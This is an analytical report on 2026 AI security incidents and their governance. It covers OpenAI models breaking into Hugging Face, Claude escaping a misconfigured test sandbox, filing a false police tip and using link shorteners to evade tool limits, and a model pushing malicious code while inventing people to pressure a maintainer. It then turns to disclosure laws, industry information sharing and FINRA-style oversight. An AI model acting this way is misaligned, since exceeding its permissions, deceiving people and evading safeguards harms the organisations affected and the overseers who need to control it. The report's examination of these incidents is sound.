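OpenAI had switched off the same kind of filter for the models that carried out the attack, because it wanted to measure their full abilities. Those models therefore worked without restrictions that applied to Hugging Face. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. METR's reviewers also ran into refusals at OpenAI's own offices until the company turned the filters off.

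Willison sees the episode as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. He is right about the harm, but giving access to anyone who claims to be a defender would let attackers in as well. OpenAI instead runs a trusted access programme that opens its models' security abilities to selected defenders, and it admitted Hugging Face after the incident. A company under attack can't wait for approval, so the programme mainly helps those who joined beforehand. It also leaves the developer to decide who counts as a defender, much as CERT/CC decided who should get early warnings. Hugging Face could manage without permission because it had the machines and skills to run a large model itself, which a hospital or small software firm generally lacks.

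### Anthropic's incidents and the false tip

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three had not noticed, so unlike Hugging Face, they could have learned of it only from Anthropic.

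Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a developer can miss its own incidents. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 test records, but the search missed a group of records that contained a fourth, from January. Staff came across those records in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious. Preparing for an outside review exposed a gap in the company's own search, which is a good argument for such reviews even when the reviewers have limited powers.

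Anthropic also introduced a filter that checks for attempts to escape a test, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When the filter detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

A search for break-ins can easily miss harm that a model does on an ordinary public website. On 18 July Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police found the tip only then, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website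 had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared on 9 October. It covers four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or a password-like token
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits on a browsing tool

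In most of these cases Claude had worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic briefed the White House about the cases involving American government websites and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked it not to.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but the Philadelphia police pointed out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reported their complaint that they had heard nothing for months. Anthropic was right about the outcome, but only because a spam filter stopped the tip. If the site had passed it on, detectives could have spent well over two months on a false lead before anyone corrected it. A company that ranks incidents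 by the harm they caused will give low priority to notices like this one, even though the recipient needs to hear quickly, precisely because the harm has not yet happened.

### A government tester's own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of a government department, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with several developers' models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 19 in all. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer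 refused.

| Incident | First unauthorised action | Responsible organisation noticed | Affected parties told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July (10 days) |
| Models under test at AISI | 25 July | 28 July | by 4 August | 4 August (10 days) |
| Claude's tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | by 7 October | 7 October | 9 October (83 days) |
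| Claude's earliest known break-in | January | August | by 9 September | 9 September (over 7 months) |

AISI and OpenAI both told the public ten days after the first unauthorised action. AISI noticed after three days and took a week to publish, while OpenAI noticed after eight and published in two. AISI was much faster at stopping the models, ending every run and isolating the machines within an hour of its alarm. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and the models were still extending their access until its staff began to stop the tests at 17:37.

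AISI may have responded quickly partly because its problem was smaller. It had 122 runs to stop, while METR counted tens of thousands of agents in the tests that OpenAI began in early July. In both organisations, the alarm came from general security monitoring not designed to watch the tests. AISI acknowledged this and said that errors in its instructions sometimes led models to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution.

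AISI also took more care over individuals than OpenAI did. Before publishing, it informed GitHub (which hosted the software project), helped remove what the agents had left there, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had contacted. OpenAI had promised to notify only the owners of the services.

Although AISI is a public body, it had the same conflict of interest, since it too was investigating itself. In August it planned a review by METR, but the two had not yet agreed on its scope. Unlike METR at OpenAI, AISI could still run the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in a simulation, with variations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking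 would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a simulation is therefore a poor excuse for what it did in July. Nobody could have established this from the original records alone.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and a summary by AISI (2026) came out on the same day, 23 October. Because the developer and the tester each analysed the same runs, readers could compare their accounts. Nobody has been able to make such a comparison for the decisions OpenAI's staff made in June and July.

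## What AI developers share with each other and owe to governments

OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about their models' break-ins in the summer of 2026. Developers also share nonpublic information with one another under a private agreement and with governments under new reporting laws.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about dangers particular to the most advanced models. Six companies take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three kinds of information covered:

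- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to get into a model or tamper with it, including who is behind them and what methods they use
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously

The recipients may use the information for nine purposes, all tied to safety or security. A company may use a rival's warning to improve its safeguards, design tests, detect attackers or repair its systems. It may also train a model on the information, but only to close a known safety gap. That limit is hard to enforce. A detailed account of how one model learned to attack networks could help a rival suppress the skill or develop it, and only the rival's staff would know which they had done.

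Members may also use what they learn to plan for incidents. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the affected developer remains responsible for responding to an actual incident, with its own technical, legal and security teams taking the lead. The agreement therefore offers members much less help than a clearinghouse, which lent to members in trouble. It also leaves out companies that members' models might harm. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into, does not belong to the Forum.

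In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, sets of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data on "dual-use" prompts, which ask for knowledge that has both legitimate and harmful uses. By May the Forum had credited the agreement's first year with "concrete safety and security improvements" at the member companies.

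These claims are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them. The Forum has not disclosed how many warnings members have shared, any flaw that a member repaired because of one, or which members contribute. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had already said that details of how the agreement was used were unclear. Unlike a working attack, the number of warnings and the usual delay before members sent them could be published without helping attackers. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell a member that reads every warning and sends none from one that contributes weekly, whereas a clearinghouse could see each bank's balance every day.

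The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, systematically shared information about incidents with others in the industry.

The Forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting. It has argued that sharing a warning should not trigger a duty to report, because such a duty would lead companies to share less. That concern is fair for minor flaws, but a developer should still have to report an event that already meets a legal test for reporting, whoever else it has told.

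### Why cooperation between rivals is legally risky

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a rival about a security flaw restrains trade very little. The legal risk grows if the companies also discuss prices or launch dates, and it is greatest if they agree to slow down together. If three developers agreed to hold back their next models for three months, their customers would wait longer for better products, and each developer would avoid the cost of racing the others. A cartel would have the same effects, whatever the developers' reasons for agreeing.

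Safety is a weaker defence in antitrust law than it may seem. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional rule against competitive bidding. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A joint safety test is very different from a ban on bidding, but an agreement among developers to delay new models is closer to one.

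An article in Just Security, a law and security publication, calls fear of antitrust law a central factor deterring AI developers from working together on these risks. It says competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. These causes are hard for outsiders to tell apart, since a company that does not want to cooperate can blame the law.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said in September that the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had quickly endorsed it. Lehane cited airlines as a precedent for rivals helping one another on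 safety. The comparison supports sharing reports of faults better than it supports a joint slowdown, which Amodei's proposal might require.

Others disagree about whether the law needs to change. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion, or whether companies needed clearer guidance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse".

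### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about listed security risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if the companies first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction.

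The listed risks include theft of models by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that make these dangers more likely. "Assistance" includes staff, software, hardware and data. The bill would therefore protect help that the Forum's agreement leaves out, such as lending engineers or computing power to another developer during an emergency.

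A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct served any other purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the arrangement was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

The protection against abuse is weaker for joint delays than for information sharing. The bill expressly rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but only in the part that covers information and assistance. Companies that agreed to a delay would have to show that they did it for security, but they would not need approval and could start as soon as they had sent the notice. Customers could still sue over conduct outside the exemption, but because the bill would keep the notices secret, they might never learn of the agreement. Still, a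 written notice with a stated scope is a better safeguard than Roosevelt had in 1907, when US Steel's representatives met with him and did not name the firm in danger.

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, names the Frontier Model Forum among the bodies through which companies could coordinate. Google, the Future of Life Institute and Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing centre, endorsed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed as endorsers. The sponsors modelled the bill's antitrust exemption on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. ArcaMax reported in June that political objections had held up that law's long-term renewal.

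Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Claims Journal gave any AI proposal a slim chance of passing before the end of 2026, and by early December there was no public sign that the exemption had become law. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

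### Duties to report incidents

Developers must give governments some information. The main requirements are recent, and they differ in what triggers a report and how quickly it is due.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and its code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Main trigger | Death or injury from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | Largely the same as California | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious security breaches |
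| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. When the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline shortens to 24 hours and the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, which may be some time after it first notices something odd. A developer that investigates slowly could therefore delay its report without breaking New York's rule.

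The European law only requires developers of the most capable models to report "without undue delay". The code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's review, signatories must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. Meta is bound by the law but refused to sign the code, so it has not accepted these deadlines.

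The European Union's penalties are much larger than California's. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe the European Union up to $600 million. California's maximum for one violation would be about $1 million, or 26 minutes of the same company's revenue. A fine that small will not worry a large developer much, but the publicity from a lawsuit by the state's Attorney General might.

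California does not release the reports as public records. Its Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous summaries each year from 2027, so for the first year outsiders cannot tell whether developers report what they should. Outsiders have the same difficulty with the Forum's agreement, but in California a public body holds the information and can act on it.

Before these laws took effect, developers had promised little about reporting. In its November 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic had said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to share" information about a model that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

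Chinese developers already had a reporting duty, but it mainly concerned unlawful content. One of them, Z.ai, told the institute that it had a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and agreed contacts for reaching government agencies within 24 hours. That is more detail than most of the American companies published, though it comes from Z.ai's own survey answer.

Congress could replace the American state laws. ArcaMax described a draft federal bill that would, for three years, override state rules on the development of AI models, and a document from the office of Representative Lori Trahan singled out the frontier safety laws of California and New York. OpenAI says it favours a federal framework from Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte. A single national rule would be simpler to follow, but its effect on safety would depend on whether it required reports at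 least as promptly as New York does. Another bill would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it was among eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by September but had not reached the House floor.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand records even if an incident meets none of these definitions, because it investigates unfair and deceptive business practices generally. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies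 had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC can compel a company to produce evidence about its safeguards and staff decisions, which METR could not do in its review of OpenAI's July incident. But the FTC has to decide whether a company misled or unfairly harmed consumers, and a developer might respond badly to an incident without doing either. The agency also usually keeps the material it collects confidential unless it brings a case.

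Deception investigations leave companies that publish detailed safety policies more exposed to enforcement than companies that publish nothing, because the FTC can test whether a company broke its published policy. Reporting duties help with this problem because they apply to companies regardless of how much they promise.

### Cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026

Reporting laws are written for cases where harm has occurred or nearly occurred. In 2026 developers also had to decide what to do with a discovery that could cause harm if it leaked.

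Anthropic had published some findings of this kind without much difficulty. On 28 July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Other discoveries did concern cryptography in use. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three developers had been talking privately to the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were progressing faster than expected on the mathematics that might unlock encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

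The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarising The New York Times). Neither company had publicly confirmed or denied the request. Reuters reported that all three companies had paused, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's almost at a standstill from November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). VandeHei was not sure that all of them had stopped. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources.

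On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Three days later the two companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the US government, and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause.

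Withholding the attack methods is easy to defend. A software maker can patch a flaw within CERT/CC's 45 days, but a weakness in the underlying mathematics cannot be patched. Users have to replace the whole method, and the two companies do not expect to finish doing so in their own systems until the first half of 2027. Publishing an attack before then would leave everyone else's systems exposed to it.

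The case for withholding everything else is weaker. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or said how badly the findings damaged them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) described the resulting rumours, including that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. The silence may have been right, since naming a standard might direct attackers to it, but it left organisations unable to judge which systems to replace first. The companies also refused to publish exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot check whether they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

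Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, objected to slowing the research itself. Her article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), supports careful disclosure and closer coordination between developers, security agencies and academic cryptographers. But she argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her article discloses that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

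Whether she is right depends on how an adversary would most likely get the discovery. If a foreign laboratory would find the same weakness within months, a pause in the United States would mostly delay defenders. If the quickest route is to steal it from an American developer, as some intelligence officials fear China might, every new result adds to what an adversary could steal, though a pause would not protect existing results. Better security at the companies would help in either case.

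The companies cited Goldwasser in support of continuing their work, but her argument only partly fits that work. Open scrutiny strengthens a cipher because many independent experts examine each attack. A finding that only two companies and the US government can see gets much less independent scrutiny, though the companies may still have good reasons to restrict access.

The government's part in this was also mostly hidden. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a "secret regulatory regime", though he considers the government's approach sensible. Even when an agency with that much influence makes a request rather than giving an order, it is hard to refuse. The government's involvement was informal, like Roosevelt's assent to the Tennessee purchase in 1907,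 and the public learned the details later.

If the NSA asked each company separately, the pauses were probably not an agreement between rivals. If the companies settled the terms among themselves, the government's encouragement would not necessarily protect them from an antitrust suit, just as Roosevelt's approval did not make US Steel's purchase legal.

The NSA was considering firmer rules by 6 December, according to Faisal's *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). The proposals would require security clearances for industry staff who do sensitive code-breaking, limit what commercial users can do with AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. The agency has the necessary expertise, but it also gathers foreign intelligence, for which an unpublished weakness can be more useful than a repaired one. Giving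 it the first look would therefore create a conflict of interest unless another body could insist on disclosure.

### Early access for defenders

Developers make a similar choice when a new model is very good at finding software flaws, and they have begun giving such models to selected defenders first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 1 September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would have its strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

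The selection follows the reasonable idea that one repair by a major software maker protects everyone who uses the product. A hospital does not need the model itself if Microsoft uses it to find and fix a flaw in Windows. But the hospital gets no such protection where it runs old or custom-built software that no selected company maintains, or where nobody installs the repair.

Many organisations are in that position. In August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that hospitals and water treatment plants were among those at risk. Few water utilities have the specialists to use such a model well, so access alone would do little for them, and they would probably gain more from help with repairs.

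The main complaint, which Simon Willison made after the Hugging Face incident, is that access is unequal. Choosing who gets early access can also distort competition, because a selected security firm can find flaws that its rivals cannot and sell that advantage to customers. Some of the selected companies are also the developer's customers, suppliers or investors. This is the sort of conflict of interest that the clearinghouse committees left unmanaged, though it does not show favouritism, since almost any sensible list would include the largest software makers.

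If developers published everything about how they choose who gets the newest tools, attackers would learn which organisations lack them. Developers could still publish their criteria, tell refused applicants the reason, and let someone outside the company review refusals. A regional hospital network or a small maker of widely used software could then at least find out whether it had failed a safety check or been overlooked.

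## Self-regulation under public supervision, from bank notes to frontier AI

The New York Clearing House wrote rules for its members and punished those who broke them, and no public official reviewed its decisions. Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body still makes and applies the rules, but a public agency approves them, reviews how the body applies them and can overrule it. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, argues for this model and lists its key features as compulsory membership, industry funding, and an agency that can direct or veto what the body does. American banking tried a version of this model soon after the panic of 1907.

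### Emergency banknotes in 1914

Congress passed the Aldrich-Vreeland Act in May 1908. It kept much of the method behind the clearinghouses' loan certificates but gave the Treasury control over issuing the emergency currency. Ten or more national banks, with combined capital and surplus of at least $5 million, could form a national currency association. A member that needed cash brought the association its customers' promissory notes. If the association accepted them, it could apply to the Treasury for emergency banknotes worth up to 75 percent of their value. All the association's members were liable for the banknotes.

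Bankers who would share any loss judged the collateral, as in the clearinghouses. But the Secretary of the Treasury decided whether local conditions justified issuing notes, and Congress set a national limit of $500 million. The notes looked much like ordinary banknotes and were plainly legal, unlike the small certificates that Southern banks had printed in 1893.

A tax encouraged banks to return the notes. It began at an annual rate of 5 percent and rose by one percentage point each month, up to 10 percent. A bank that took $100,000 in notes for three months would have paid $1,500. In December 1913 Congress cut the rate to 3 percent for the first three months, which halved the cost to $750. No bank had used the currency by then, perhaps because of the tax, but there had also been no panic.

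The arrangement was tested when war broke out in Europe. Foreign investors rushed to sell American shares and take the proceeds home in gold, and the New York Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914. Within days the Treasury began to release emergency notes it had printed years earlier, and Congress let the Secretary, William McAdoo, exceed the old limits on issuing them. Banks took out more than $380 million in all. At the peak, in late October, more than $360 million was in circulation, close to a quarter of the currency the public had held before the war. Unlike in 1907, banks did not suspend cash payments, and they had retired nearly all the notes by the middle of 1915.

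Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz saw this as evidence that the Act worked. It probably did, since depositors who wanted cash could get it. But the stock exchange also stayed shut for more than four months, which spared brokers and their lenders a collapse in prices, and clearinghouses in several cities issued loan certificates again. One crisis cannot show how much each measure contributed.

The Act also eventually dealt with outsiders better than the clearinghouses had. It originally served only national banks, which excluded the kind of trust companies at the centre of the 1907 panic. In August 1914 Congress let McAdoo extend it to state banks and trust companies that joined the new Federal Reserve System or agreed to join.

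### How the Federal Reserve divided control

Congress had created that system in December 1913, but its banks did not open until November 1914, after the worst of the crisis. The Federal Reserve Act set up twelve regional reserve banks that could lend to their members and issue currency. National banks had to join and buy shares in their regional bank, while state banks could choose whether to join. Members elected six of each reserve bank's nine directors, and three of those six had to come from commerce, farming or industry instead of banking. A public board in Washington appointed the remaining three directors.

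That board consisted of the Treasury Secretary, the Comptroller of the Currency and five people chosen by the President. It could review the interest rates that the reserve banks charged and remove their officers. Bankers had no seats on the board, only an advisory council with one member from each region.

Both sides objected. Many bankers had preferred an earlier plan by Senator Nelson Aldrich, under which banks would have chosen most of the directors of a single national reserve association. They feared that politicians would control credit and asked for seats on the Washington board. President Woodrow Wilson refused, arguing that no private interest should help run the public body that supervised it. Critics of Wall Street still thought he had conceded too much. Charles Lindbergh, a Minnesota congressman whose campaign against the "money trust" had helped bring about the Pujo inquiry,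 argued that the Act would legalize the financiers' power.

The division of control caused trouble for twenty years. In 1927 the board ordered the Chicago reserve bank to lower its lending rate against the wishes of its directors. From February to August 1929 it repeatedly refused to let New York raise its rate to restrain lending to stock speculators. From 1930 to 1933 about 9,000 banks failed, many of them small banks outside the system that could not borrow from it. Friedman and Schwartz argue that the Federal Reserve's existence made matters worse because commercial banks relied on it to respond instead of acting together as they had in 1907. If so, a public supervisor that fails can leave people less protected than if it had never existed, because the private arrangements it replaced have decayed. In 1935 Congress gave the board more power over the regional banks and removed the Treasury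 Secretary and the Comptroller from its membership.

### FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission

The usual model for AI proposals is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that regulates American brokerage firms. It was formed in 2007, when the brokers' own association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the share and bond markets, supervises it. Brokers who deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes its rules cannot simply leave.

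According to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget, almost as large as the SEC's. The industry funds it, mostly through fees. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 industry governors. This is a large change from the clearinghouse committees, where bankers ruled on their competitors.

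FINRA sends its proposed rules to the SEC. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them. FINRA's staff inspect firms and can bring charges that lead to fines, repayment of customers, suspension or a permanent ban. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The banks that the New York Clearing House cut off in October 1907 had no comparable way to appeal.

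FINRA's predecessor was meant to police the dealers on the Nasdaq market, who were also its members. The dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar, and in 1994 two economists found that dealers in many leading shares almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents, so a customer who bought and sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the gap instead of perhaps $125. Neither the association nor the SEC had stopped the practice. The SEC then required more public members on the association's board. Public supervision did not prevent the dealers from capturing their regulator, but it allowed the SEC to change the board once outsiders had exposed the problem.

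Bernard Madoff's fraud, which came to light in 2008, counts against both self-regulation and public supervision. Madoff was a prominent figure in the industry, and the SEC missed the fraud despite repeated warnings. FINRA later created an office for whistleblowers.

Critics also say that FINRA discloses too little and has a conflict of interest in spending the fines it collects. People it investigates lack the protection against self-incrimination that they would have against the government. According to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*, FINRA appears open to outside recommendations for making enforcement more transparent. Thomas treats such complaints as faults that a new law for AI could avoid. Congress may be able to avoid the problem with fines by directing them elsewhere, but requiring a private body to give more protection to the people it investigates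 would also slow it down, and speed is one reason for having it.

### From Hassabis's plan to the Standards Authority

In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation of AI, and Google's followed FINRA's structure. In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, went further in a personal essay, proposing a federally supervised American body to test the most powerful systems before public release. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because it would need top researchers and a lot of computing power. He wanted it running by the end of the year.

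The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported that Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted independent testing before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. They disagreed about how much power Washington should have.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The government was already intervening without such a regulator. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House had put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

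No formal regulator followed. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

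On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report, gives its planned work as:

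- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The reporting rules are the part closest to crisis response and the least developed. Neither Stan nor 李 describes what would trigger a report, how soon a developer would have to file it, who would read it or whether the public would see it. A common definition of a reportable incident that included near misses could have obliged OpenAI to report the agents' seizure of an internal server on 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. But if the reports went only to a body run by the developers, they would add little to what the Frontier Model Forum's members can already tell one another.

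The founders have also not settled who would join. Meta and many developers of open-weight models are not expected to face the first evaluations, though they might later if their models became capable enough. The Authority itself would set the benchmarks for deciding this. Some members of the working group want the Authority to run its own tests because they doubt that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the resources, but the two bodies have not divided the work.

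The candidates for its leadership include Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list. Christiano would be an adviser rather than a governor, but FINRA's test of independence would probably bar someone with his tie to OpenAI from a public seat. Any AI regulator would face a similar difficulty, because few people understand these models and have no connection to the companies.

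### The White House accord and its December deadlines

Five days after the Authority's plans became public, President Trump met the companies' leaders and obtained a different promise. The one-page accord of 29 September commits each company to internal controls, an internal team to oversee them, outside evaluation and review by independent board members. *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the accord makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only a start.

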